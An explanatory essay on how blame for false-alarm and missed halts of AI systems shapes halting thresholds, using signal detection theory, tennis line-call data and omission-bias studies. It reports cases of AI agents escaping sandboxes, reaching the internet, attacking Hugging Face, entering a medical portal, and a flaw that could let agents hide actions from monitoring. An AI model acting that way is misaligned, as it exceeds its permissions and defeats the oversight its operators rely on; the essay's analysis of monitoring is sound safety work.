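# Blame for False-Alarm Halts and for Missed Halts of AI Systems

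## What a halt is and the four ways it can turn out

A halt is a decision to stop, suspend, withdraw or pause an AI system, its release or its training. Companies and governments halt AI systems because they fear some harm, such as a model breaking into someone else's computers. They usually have to decide before they know whether the fear is justified, so they can err by stopping a harmless system or by letting a dangerous one run. People often claim in debates about AI safety that stopping a harmless system draws far more blame than leaving a dangerous one running, and that those with the power to stop a system therefore use it too late.

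The decision to halt can fall to a few people with very little time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, sets out a rule for such cases. Automated detectors inspect the internal activity of OpenAI's more capable models and pass anything suspicious to further automated systems, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive.

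Suppose an engineer on one of these teams gets such a page at night. The log shows that an agent (a model that acts on its own, for instance by running code or searching the web) has tried to reach an address outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The log shows no useful reply, so perhaps the attempt failed and nothing happened. Real alerts have been ambiguous in this way. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI found some earlier cases in which an agent's failure to get the information it sought had been mistaken for a sign that it never got out, although requests had reached outside services.

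The engineer can stop the run or let it go on, and the danger is either real or it is not. That gives four outcomes:

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | Correct halt | False-alarm halt (false halt) |
| **No halt** | Missed halt (miss) | Correct continuation |

The layout comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise. In that theory, the four cells are called hit, false alarm, miss and correct rejection.

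The table leaves out time, and many halts come late. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from its sandbox. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it kept going until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. The case was a miss for those two and a half hours and then became a correct halt. If the alert carried the highest priority, the stop took five times as long as the August rule allows.

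Whether a danger was real also depends on which danger was feared. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* reports that the agent used its freedom to send 20 or more queries to an outside chatbot, including one asking for the capital of France. If the feared danger was unauthorised access, it was real. If it was damage to somebody, nobody knows whether another day of running would have caused any. A halt removes much of the evidence that would show whether the danger was real.

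A wrong outcome also doesn't prove that anyone decided badly. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is bound to produce false halts, because some harmless flags will take longer than half an hour to clear. An engineer who pauses a run under that rule has done her job, even if she learns the next morning that the run was harmless and the halt was false.

### Who stops what

Halts differ in who makes the decision, in what they interrupt, and in how easily anyone can undo them.

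| Kind of halt | Who decides | What it interrupts | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | Software, on a condition that engineers set beforehand | One run or one service | Yes, often quickly |
| Product withdrawal | The company that runs the system | The work of everyone who uses it | Yes, but users may have lost work or gone elsewhere |
| Pause in training | The developer | Research and the releases that depend on it | Yes, unless the developer abandons the model |
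| Cancelled release | The developer | Launch plans | Yes, while the model is still worth releasing |
| Government order | A minister or an agency | Whatever the order covers | Only if the government lifts it or a court overturns it |

With an automatic stop, engineers make the main decision in advance, when they choose the trigger. If it fires without cause, the blame belongs with whoever chose the trigger and hardly at all with the person on duty. Restarting also carries risks. On 4 March 2026, developers using OpenAI's API had about half an hour of errors and delays, which OpenAI (2026) traced to a scheduling system that ran a large batch of queued actions all at once. This was an infrastructure fault unrelated to a dangerous model, but any halt that lets work pile up could cause similar problems when the system restarts.

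A withdrawal causes more disruption when more people rely on the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a small withdrawal, in which the company paused limited internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not caught. An officer of the software vendor ThoughtSpot discusses a broad one in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, arguing that most large organisations run thousands of models, agents and outside services on shared infrastructure, so shutting all of it down to stop one agent would stop much of the business too. A vendor has reasons to dislike shutdowns, but the point about shared infrastructure still holds.

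Pauses in training have turned out to be reversible. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". After the September incident the company paused training again, and according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) it restarted on 1 October. OpenAI said that it would not resume training the model that had got out, so the same incident led to a reversible halt of the research programme and a permanent halt of one model.

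A cancelled release takes away nothing that anyone outside the company already had. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* covers GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI said "didn't quite meet the bar". If that was a false halt, the loss is what people would have done with the model, and no customer can point to a service that shut down.

When a government orders a halt, the company no longer makes the decision. In June 2026, a government order suspended Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had already deployed. Some American lawmakers want the government to have a standing power to do this. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland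 Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The bill was still in committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing, which is an odd gap because the Hugging Face attack began inside a test. A rival bill from Senator John Kennedy would leave control of the switch with the companies. The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment outright, arguing that the country cannot simply turn AI off.

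### Harm, blame and penalty

Arguments about halting often fail to distinguish harm, blame and penalty, which don't always occur together. Harm is the loss the error causes. A false halt wastes computing time, delays research or cuts off users, and a missed halt lets the feared event happen. Blame is other people's judgement that someone did wrong. Penalty is what the blamed person or company then suffers, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a lost job.

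The September incident brought OpenAI considerable blame, although the known harm was slight. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told reporters it was unfortunate that OpenAI's models could still get online after it had tightened security. She wondered whether the company would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this" and resume training. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, concluded that the improvements after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. Both blamed OpenAI for the security lapse and did not object to the pause.

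Whether anyone is penalized depends on a further decision by an employer, a court or a legislature. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company that defied an emergency order to stop could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, regardless of how much harm resulted. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes another bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would establish causes and recommend remedies, but nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. A person whose mistake the board described in detail might still struggle to find another job.

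A difference in blame may simply reflect a difference in harm. If shutting off a hospital's system unnecessarily kills patients, and a missed halt elsewhere wastes an afternoon of computing, people ought to blame the hospital's false halt more. A blame asymmetry, as the term is used here, is a difference between the blame expected for a false halt and for a miss that the difference in harm does not account for. It can distort a decision because the person deciding bears the blame and the penalty herself, while most of the harm falls on others. It does so by shifting her halt threshold, the probability of danger above which she stops the system.

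### The default

The default is what continues if nobody decides anything. Before release, the default is normally that the public does not have the model. Somebody has to approve the launch, so a halt means withholding approval. After release, the default is that the model keeps running, so somebody has to act to halt it, and a miss requires no action.

The same error therefore looks different before and after release. An official who wrongly pulls a product takes something from its users, while a manager who wrongly holds one back only fails to give them something. People tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting, which psychologists call omission bias. If this bias carries over to AI, false halts should draw more blame after release than before it, and missed halts should draw less. An announced launch date makes this distinction less clear,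 because holding the model back then breaks a promise, which feels much more like an act.

Law can also set the default. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before sharing them more widely. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or clearance, so a developer is free to release a model if officials do nothing. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would require a 30-day review by the National Security Agency, which could be extended by another 30 days. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying a model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so official inaction could lead to release even under compulsory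 review.

OpenAI reversed the default inside its own research clusters. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it paused every run of its frontier models there that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then cleared the workloads one at a time, keeping each one paused until someone had established that it could safely resume. The 30-minute rule applies the same default to a single alert, so unresolved doubt leads to a pause. However, such a default has to be built into the systems as well as written into policy. On 20 September, OpenAI had relied on an automatic stop, but it failed and the run continued without anyone deciding that it should.

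### The claim in its strong and weak forms

The strong form of the claim is that hardly anyone blames a person or company for a miss, that is, for leaving a dangerous system running. The weak form is that people blame misses less often, later or less personally than false halts that did about as much harm.

A few clear cases are enough to refute the strong form, and for companies they already exist. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The September miss drew criticism from Von Arx and Kahn. Halting has critics too. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes Trump telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that "they want to stop our progress". He was talking about national policy, so it would be a stretch to count this as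 blame for OpenAI's pause.

The weak form is harder to test, and each part of it could fail separately. "Less often" would be wrong if, among errors of similar harm, at least as large a share of misses as of false halts drew blame. Testing this requires comparing rates, because raw counts can mislead. Suppose there were a hundred false halts and two misses, and officials came under attack for ten of the false halts and both misses. More false halts than misses would have drawn blame, but the rate would be one in ten for false halts and 100% for misses.

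The claim that blame for misses comes later would be wrong if it came as quickly as blame for false halts, counting from the error. The starting point matters because a miss can stay hidden for weeks. Mediafax reports that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, and nobody was in a position to blame anyone before then. The Australian government heard of it on 10 September.

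If inquiries and newspapers single out individuals for misses as readily as for false halts, that would be evidence against "less personally". In the September case, Stan writes of "a staff member" and Hindustan Times of a "human reviewer", and the criticism went to OpenAI. That fits the weak form, but a full comparison would also need a false halt of similar size, to see whether the press named the person who ordered it.

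Some errors of both kinds also never become public. The Straits Times reports that the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A miss of that kind might never be discovered, so no one would be blamed for it. Newspapers also seldom report a false alarm in which an engineer pauses a run for an afternoon, finds nothing and restarts it.

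Finally, proving an asymmetry in blame would still not show that blame makes people halt too late. They would also have to expect the blame and hold back because of it. Fear may not be behind every late stop. In the September delay, according to OpenAI, an automatic stop failed, and the company responded by revising its procedures for stepping in. Showing that blame causes delay would require evidence that people facing the same danger and potential harm wait longer when they expect to be held responsible for a false alarm.

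## The threshold for halting and how blame moves it

Someone deciding whether to halt an AI system needs to estimate how likely the danger is and compare that estimate with a threshold for halting. Fear of blame can raise the threshold even if the estimate is perfect. Signal detection theory treats the estimate and the threshold separately, so analysts can use it to work out how far a given amount of blame moves the threshold and how much that harms everyone else.

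### Evidence and criterion

Suppose a monitoring program gives every flagged run a suspicion score. Harmless runs get a range of scores, because ordinary software sometimes does odd things. Dangerous runs score higher on average, but the two ranges overlap. Even a careful engineer can't tell from a score in the overlap which kind of run produced it.

The sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average scores of dangerous and harmless runs, measured in standard deviations. At a d' of 0, the two ranges of scores coincide, so the score can't distinguish dangerous runs from harmless ones. At a d' of 1.5, the average dangerous run scores higher than about 93% of harmless runs, but the ranges still overlap enough to cause many mistakes.

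The criterion is the score above which the engineer halts a run. It determines the hit rate, which is the share of dangerous runs she halts, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless runs she halts. If she lowers the criterion, both rates go up. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. A better monitor has a higher curve. If the engineer only becomes more nervous or more relaxed, she moves along the same curve.

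### The rule for halting

The best criterion depends on how bad each error is. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) sets out the standard method, which multiplies the value of each of the four outcomes by its probability and adds up the results. For a halt, the four values reduce to two differences. C_FA is how much worse it is to halt a harmless system than to let it run. C_M is how much worse it is to miss a dangerous system than to halt it in time.

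If the probability of danger is q, halting costs (1 − q) × C_FA on average and continuing costs q × C_M. Halting is therefore cheaper when

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M).

The right-hand side is the halt threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false halt.

The probability q already takes the score into account. To turn the threshold into a criterion, the engineer also needs the base rate p, which is how often the danger is real among all flagged runs. By Bayes' rule, the odds of danger after seeing a score are the odds beforehand, p/(1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often dangerous runs produce that score than harmless ones do. The rule then becomes to halt when

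likelihood ratio > ((1 − p)/p) × (C_FA/C_M).

A rarer danger calls for stronger evidence, and a costlier miss justifies acting on weaker evidence.

Computer scientists know this as Chow's rule, after papers from 1957 and 1970 on classifiers that may decline to decide a case. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, applies it to an AI system that does a narrow range of work and passes everything else on. He argues that the threshold is an economic quantity, so a system is badly built if nobody can change its threshold when the stakes change. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that acts alone only when its uncertainty is below a limit. When the penalty for an error was small compared with the penalty for handing over the decision, the best limit was 1.0, so the robot always acted alone. When the penalty for an error was 20 times that for a handover, the best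 limit dropped to 0.236.

### A rare and costly danger

In an invented case, a false halt costs $50 million and a miss costs an extra $5 billion. The danger is real in 2% of flagged runs. The monitor has a d' of 1.5, and its scores for dangerous and safe runs follow bell curves of the same width.

The halt threshold is 50/(50 + 5,000), or about 1%. The likelihood ratio has to exceed (0.98/0.02) × (50/5,000), which is 0.49. For bell curves of equal width, the criterion is d'/2 + ln(0.49)/d', which is 0.75 − 0.48, or about 0.27 standard deviations above the average harmless run. About 89% of dangerous runs and 39% of harmless ones score higher than this.

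Out of 1,000 flagged runs, 20 are dangerous and 980 are harmless. Engineers following the rule halt about 18 of the dangerous runs and miss the other two. They also halt about 384 of the harmless runs, or about 22 false halts for each correct one.

No other criterion for halting does better with this monitor, even though 96% of the halts are false and anyone who looked only at them might conclude that the engineers were panicking. The two kinds of error together cost about 30 million per flagged run, compared with 100 million per run for never halting and 49 million for always halting. Engineers with no monitor should halt every time, because the base rate of 2% is already above the threshold of 1%. The monitor is useful because it identifies runs that are safe enough to leave alone.

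Most halts under a well-run policy for a rare but very serious danger will be false alarms. A long list of false halts is therefore evidence of bad judgement only if the critic can also say how common the danger is, how good the monitor is and how bad each kind of error is.

### Personal losses instead of social costs

So far the engineer has acted as though she bore the full loss from each error herself. Suppose instead that she considers only what will happen to her. If she orders a false halt, she has a 0.9 chance of losing 10, in units that combine her pay, standing and prospects. If she misses a danger, she has a 0.1 chance of losing 30. The next section discusses why the chances might differ so much.

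Her expected loss is 9 for a false halt and 3 for a miss, so her personal threshold is 9/(9 + 3), or 75%. Her criterion rises from 0.27 to about 4.1, and her hit rate falls from 89% to about 0.5%. When she does halt, she is right about four times out of five, so her record of halts looks far better than before, but society's expected loss is almost the same as if she never halted anything.

In this example, the penalty for a miss is three times as heavy as for a false halt, but she still halts too rarely because she will probably escape the penalty for a miss. Someone who compared only the severity of the penalties would get the direction of the bias wrong.

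Equal blame for misses and false halts wouldn't fix the problem either. In this example, a miss harms society 100 times as much as a false halt, so she will choose the right threshold only if a miss also hurts her 100 times as much on average. The table shows the results for other ratios, with the same monitor and base rate.

| Her expected loss from a miss, relative to a false halt | Halt threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost to society per flagged run |
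|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 0.5% | 0.002% | 99.5 million |
| Equal | 50% | 3% | 0.04% | 97 million |
| 10 times | 9% | 38% | 3.5% | 64 million |
| 100 times | 1% | 89% | 39% | 30 million |
| 333 times | 0.3% | 98% | 70% | 36 million |

Every row except the fourth contains a blame asymmetry, because the engineer's losses are out of proportion to the harm. Even an engineer who expects to lose ten times as much from a miss as from a false alarm fails to halt the system in most dangerous cases.

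The last row shows the opposite mistake. Suppose that after a scandal the company always blames her for a miss, and she loses 3,000 each time, while she still loses 9 on average for a false halt. She then halts 70% of harmless runs and makes about 35 false halts for each correct one. A loss of 900 per miss would have given her the right incentive. With these particular figures, halting too often does much less harm than halting too rarely, but that would change if halts did more harm or misses did less.

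The company could also leave the penalty for a miss unchanged and reduce the engineer's expected loss from a false halt from 9 to 0.03 by protecting people who halt in good faith. A written rule, such as OpenAI's 30-minute rule, may provide some of this protection, because she can say she followed it.

### Do people really move their thresholds?

An engineer who shifted her threshold from 1% to 75% would be calculating her own interests more precisely than real people do. Lynn and colleagues note that people do not easily adapt their criterion when experimenters change the payoffs in signal detection tasks. The table is best read as showing which way blame moves the threshold and how far it could move it.

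Tennis offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. An official who calls a ball "out" during a rally stops play, so a wrong "out" call resembles a false halt and a wrong "in" call resembles a missed one. In 2006 tournaments began letting players challenge calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that calculates where the ball landed and shows the result to the whole stadium. Overturning an "in" call normally settles the point. Overturning an "out" call is more awkward because the rally has already stopped, and the umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it.

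Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 matches played without this review with 589 played under it. For balls that landed within 20 mm of the line, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 percentage points and wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 points. Officials had become more reluctant to stop play but no less accurate overall, which suggests that their criterion moved without their sensitivity getting worse. Within matches, they also reacted more strongly to public reversals of wrong "out" calls than to reversals of wrong "in" calls.

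This fits the idea that people avoid the error that is more unpleasant for them. However, tournaments did not adopt Hawk-Eye at random. Among events observed both with and without review, the shift was smaller and could have been due to chance. The officials may also have been learning from the corrections. An overturned line call is also much less embarrassing than a false halt that costs millions.

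Almog and colleagues also cite Albright's research on bail hearings, which found that lenient recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same. One explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge from blame if the decision goes wrong. If so, the 30-minute rule could protect engineers in the same way.

Changing who pays for an error can change how much risk people accept. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional who chooses between a safe activity, which is worth nothing to him, and a risky one worth V. With probability q, the risky activity causes harm H to other people and a loss d to him, mainly to his reputation. If he has to compensate the victims, he plays safe when q is above V/(H + d), which is also the right threshold for society. If following an AI system's advice lets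 him shift the compensation to its developer, his threshold rises to V/d. With V at 50, H at 5,000 and d at 100, the threshold rises from about 1% to 50%.

Shifting liability from the user to the developer often makes the user reckless, but in some cases in the model it makes him too cautious. A liable user has a reason to check the AI's output and go ahead if it passes. If the developer is liable instead, the user may know that he won't bother to check, and if he still fears for his reputation, he avoids the risky activity altogether. The model is about using AI advice and includes no blame for needless caution, so it can't show whether false halts attract too much blame. It does show that predicting the effect of a change in liability requires knowing whether people can check first.

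### Better detectors, smaller halts and waiting

A better detector helps both the public-spirited engineer and the self-interested one. If d' doubles from 1.5 to 3 in the invented case, the best policy catches 96% of dangers with a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the average cost falls from 30 million to about 9 million. There are still about five false halts for each correct one. For the engineer whose personal threshold is 75%, the hit rate rises from 0.5% to about 44%. Blame does less damage when the evidence is strong because more dangerous runs exceed even a high threshold.

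When a miss is the worse error, it may be better to train a detector without weighting misses more heavily and adjust its predictions afterwards than to build the weighting into training. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on chest X-rays in *Misaligned by Design*. They trained one set of models with errors on pneumonia cases weighted 99 times as heavily as errors on other cases. They trained another set without weights, then adjusted its predictions to reflect the same 99-to-1 ratio. The second set's loss on the weighted measure was about 7% lower.

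This is because training affects both what a model learns and what it chooses. A model penalized heavily for missing pneumonia can do well by predicting pneumonia almost everywhere, so it gains little from learning to tell the cases apart. Adjusting after training avoids this. The final diagnoses improved less than the predicted probabilities did, and for some conditions they didn't improve at all. Autor and colleagues also suggest that the problem grows with the number of categories, so a detector that only has to separate dangerous from harmless may suffer less. Still, it seems wise to have the detector estimate the probability as accurately as it can, and to account for how bad each kind of error is when setting the threshold.

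Cheaper halts lower the threshold. If engineers can undo a false halt quickly enough that it costs 5 million instead of 50 million, the threshold falls to 0.1%. They should then halt about 90% of harmless runs, and the average cost still drops to about 5 million. This assumes that people keep taking the alerts seriously, which might be hard when so many are false.

A partial halt is a middle option. Suppose cutting off an agent's internet access costs 5 million if the danger is not real and prevents 60% of the harm, or 3 billion, if it is. Cutting access is better than doing nothing once the probability of danger passes 5/(5 + 3,000), or about 0.17%. A full halt costs another 45 million if the danger is not real and prevents the remaining 2 billion of harm if it is, so it becomes the better choice above 45/(45 + 2,000), or about 2.2%. Between those two probabilities, the engineer should cut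 off the agent's internet access but leave it running.

Waiting for more evidence can be better than deciding now whether to halt. Suppose the engineer will know the truth tomorrow, and that if the danger is real, a share h of the expected harm will happen before then. She should halt now only if the probability of danger is above C_FA/(C_FA + h × C_M). If h is 10%, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. If h is 50%, it rises only to 2%. Waiting makes sense when the evidence will arrive and most of the harm would come later. A fast-moving cyberattack does much of its harm before the evidence arrives, so the engineer does better to halt first and investigate while the system is down, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

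### When a false alarm costs more than a miss

Everything above assumes that a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied a case where a miss is the less serious error. They used simulated robot arms controlled by two AI models, with monitors that raise an alarm when an attempt seems to be failing. After an alarm, the robot stops, resets and tries again. The researchers measured losses in resets and counted a typical successful attempt as a tenth of a reset.

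They then calculated a break-even false-alarm rate, at which acting on the alarms costs as much as ignoring them. It equals the odds of failure times the average running cost that alarms save per failure, divided by the cost of one false alarm.

One of the models failed in 13.7% of its attempts. A simple monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, detected 88% of those failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. Stopping at that point saved about 0.09 of a reset, while a false alarm wasted about 1.24 resets. The break-even false-alarm rate was 1.01%, but the actual rate was 7.25%. For the other model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that spotted every failure at the first step would have had a break-even false-alarm rate of only 2.0–3.3%.

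On these figures, about two thirds of the first model's alarms were correct, but the robot would still have done better to ignore them. With those penalties for errors, stopping makes sense only when failure is at least about 93% likely. In the hypothetical AI case, only 4% of the halts were correct, but the halting policy was still the best available. Its break-even false-alarm rate is above 100%, so no number of false halts could have made it worse than never halting.

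When the researchers chose alarm thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response never raised an alarm in the final test. Letting the robot freeze, back away and carry on, instead of resetting it, cut the extra cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. Even then, in the two main settings, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening. One monitor did save money in a harder setting, where the robot failed about a third of the time.

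Many alarms also came too late. Of 66 failures by the first model, only 14 included any moment at which carrying on gave the robot a good chance of success. When the gentler response was also available, 34 included a moment with a good chance of success. An accurate alarm after the last such moment might still not rescue the attempt.

All of this took place in simulation, and every failure was a robot running out of time, so by design a missed halt caused no damage or injury. The results therefore don't suggest that AI developers halt too often. They do show why knowing that a monitor is accurate isn't enough. One of the other monitors, tuned for a false-alarm rate of 5%, had a rate of 26.5% on new data. A company that relies on automatic stops should measure the actual false-alarm rate and compare it with the rate it can tolerate.

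### What the calculation leaves out

The biggest unknown is the base rate of a new kind of danger. Qian points out that past records are a poor guide to rare catastrophes, and that a well-run system provides few catastrophes to learn from because it avoids them.

Small disagreements about how often a rare event occurs can greatly change the hit rate. If the engineers in the invented case think the base rate is 0.2% when it is really 2%, the hit rate falls from 89% to about 37%. It falls by almost the same amount if an engineer knows the true base rate but expects to lose only 10 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm, instead of 100 times. An outsider who saw only the halts could not tell whether she had underestimated the danger or was protecting herself, and she might not know either. A record of late halts is therefore weak evidence that blame caused them.

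The costs are uncertain too. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* relies on the user to supply them, as any such method must. A company can estimate what a day of lost computing costs, but it has much less evidence for estimating the cost of an attack that has never happened.

As the possible loss C_M grows without limit, the halt threshold falls towards zero, and the rule recommends a halt on any suspicion. Qian shows that if a detector's miss rate stays fixed while the possible loss keeps growing, the losses from using it eventually exceed the gains. To prevent this, either the miss rate has to fall in proportion as the loss rises, or someone has to cap the loss, for example by limiting how much the system can spend.

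Improving the detector is surprisingly easy in his model, but only if the detector has information that separates dangerous cases from safe ones. If an agent can hide its actions from the monitor, as evaluators found was possible inside OpenAI, d' is zero for those actions and no threshold will help.

Finally, the formula describes one person deciding alone. Suppose five engineers each receive independent evidence and use the criterion from the invented case. If any one of them can order a halt, they will stop about 92% of harmless runs. Requiring all five to agree reduces that to less than 1%, but they will then stop only 56% of dangerous runs. In practice colleagues look at much the same logs, so the two rules would differ less. Each engineer also knows that others are watching, and may wait for someone else to risk the false halt.

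## Why a false halt is charged to the person who ordered it

In the invented case, the engineer had a 0.9 chance of suffering for a false halt and only a 0.1 chance of suffering for a miss. There are good reasons to expect a gap in real cases too, and some of them have nothing to do with how people feel about caution.

### How blame finds the halter

Suppose an operator pauses a training run overnight and the alert turns out to be harmless. The log shows the time and her name. The loss starts immediately, because idle computers cost nearly as much as busy ones, and the finance team can calculate it by morning. The people affected notice too, whether they are researchers whose experiment is late or, if she shut down a product, customers who see error messages. Everything was working until she stopped it, so they don't have to imagine what would have happened otherwise.

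If an operator lets a dangerous run continue, there may be no record of a decision, because letting it continue requires no action. Several colleagues could also have stopped it, and each can blame the others. The harm may start weeks later and fall on strangers, who then have to work out where it came from. Even OpenAI took weeks to discover that its agent had got into an Australian medical portal.

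This gap would exist even if everyone judged acts and failures to act by the same standard. It also depends on details that a company can change. In the September incident, a staff member acknowledged the alert within three minutes, so there is a record of when the halt was missed and, at least inside the company, of who missed it. Some false halts are also hard to trace. If a company wrongly cancels a release, the people who would have benefited most may never find out.

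### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Omission bias would widen the gap further. The best-known experiments on it concern vaccines, which, like halts, are precautions that sometimes cause harm.

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely but has side effects that kill some children. The students named the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make vaccination compulsory. Anyone who only wanted the fewest deaths would accept a rate of up to 9 in 10,000. Only 9% of the students accepted a rate that high, 57% named a figure from 1 to 8, and 23% would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine.

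When the students learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the disease anyway, the share who accepted the maximum rose to 47%. Much of the objection, then, was to killing children who would otherwise have lived. A halt redistributes harm in a similar way, since it may protect strangers while harming users who were in no danger from the system.

A second experiment concerned missing information. On average, students would vaccinate their own child if the vaccine killed no more than about 5.5 in 10,000. Ritov and Baron then added that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine and no test could identify them, but that the overall death rate was unchanged. The average limit fell to about 4.4. Telling students about a similarly unidentifiable group vulnerable to the disease made no significant difference. If engineers think like this, they will give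 more weight to not knowing what a halt will break than to not knowing what the system will do if it keeps running.

Some of the students gave responsibility as a reason for their reluctance. One wrote, "It would have been my fault if the child died from the vaccine."

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, found the same pattern outside vaccination. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 65% judged the silence less immoral, and only one student judged it worse. The bias also affected the penalty. When the students imagined themselves on a jury, 34 would make the player pay more if he had recommended the dressing, 14 would make him pay the same either way, and none would make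 him pay more for silence.

Most of those who judged silence less harshly said the player had done less to cause the stomach ache. The opponent had chosen the dressing himself. A missed halt also usually has another cause people can blame, such as the AI system, the company that trained it or a hacker who misused it. When someone halts a harmless system, the halt is the obvious cause of the loss.

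The tennis player meant to do harm, but people who halt AI systems generally don't. In another of the experiments, which is closer to their situation, an infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented this had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Forty-eight people rated both options from the viewpoint of a doctor, a patient and a public health official. In 13% of the comparisons, they preferred to do nothing, although that was riskier. When Spranca and colleagues swapped the percentages, people preferred the riskier treatment in only 2% of comparisons. One person who preferred inaction wrote that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". Still, people seldom chose the worse option just to avoid acting when the numbers were this clear.

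### How well the finding has held up

Critics of this research argued that vaccination is too complicated a case to reveal a general bias, and that people might judge differently if they saw only the act or only the omission. In *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested the second point by repeating the tennis story, and another about a lying witness, with 313 Americans. Each participant read only one ending to each story.

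Participants still judged harmful acts more immoral than harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, someone judging the act would be harsher than someone judging the omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The difference is noticeable, but far too small to let everyone who fails to act escape blame.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, estimated the average omission bias at 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Some of its tests suggested publication bias, although the effect survived most corrections for it. Omission bias was stronger in people's judgements of others than in their own decisions. Someone deciding whether to halt might therefore have little omission bias herself but still hesitate because she expects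 it from others.

There is less evidence from real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination* (1994), Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, asking whether they had vaccinated their children. Jamison and colleagues count the results as support for omission bias outside the laboratory, but the magazine's readers may not be typical parents.

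### When doing nothing is the mistake people regret

Psychologists have also studied which mistakes people regret. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors who each missed out on $1,200, one by switching shares and the other by deciding not to switch. A large majority of participants thought the one who switched would feel more regret. Kahneman and Tversky argued that doing nothing is normal, so it is easier to imagine an unusual act not happening than an act that never took place.

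If so, the result should reverse when acting is the normal thing to do. Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002), in *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, tested this with 165 Dutch students and a story about two football coaches. One coach fields three new players, the other keeps the same team, and both lose 3–0. When the students knew nothing about earlier matches, about three quarters of them thought that the coach who made changes would feel more regret. When both teams had won their previous match 4–0, about nine in ten thought so. When both had lost it 4–0, about two thirds thought that the coach who had changed nothing would feel worse. (These shares follow from the paper's test statistics.)

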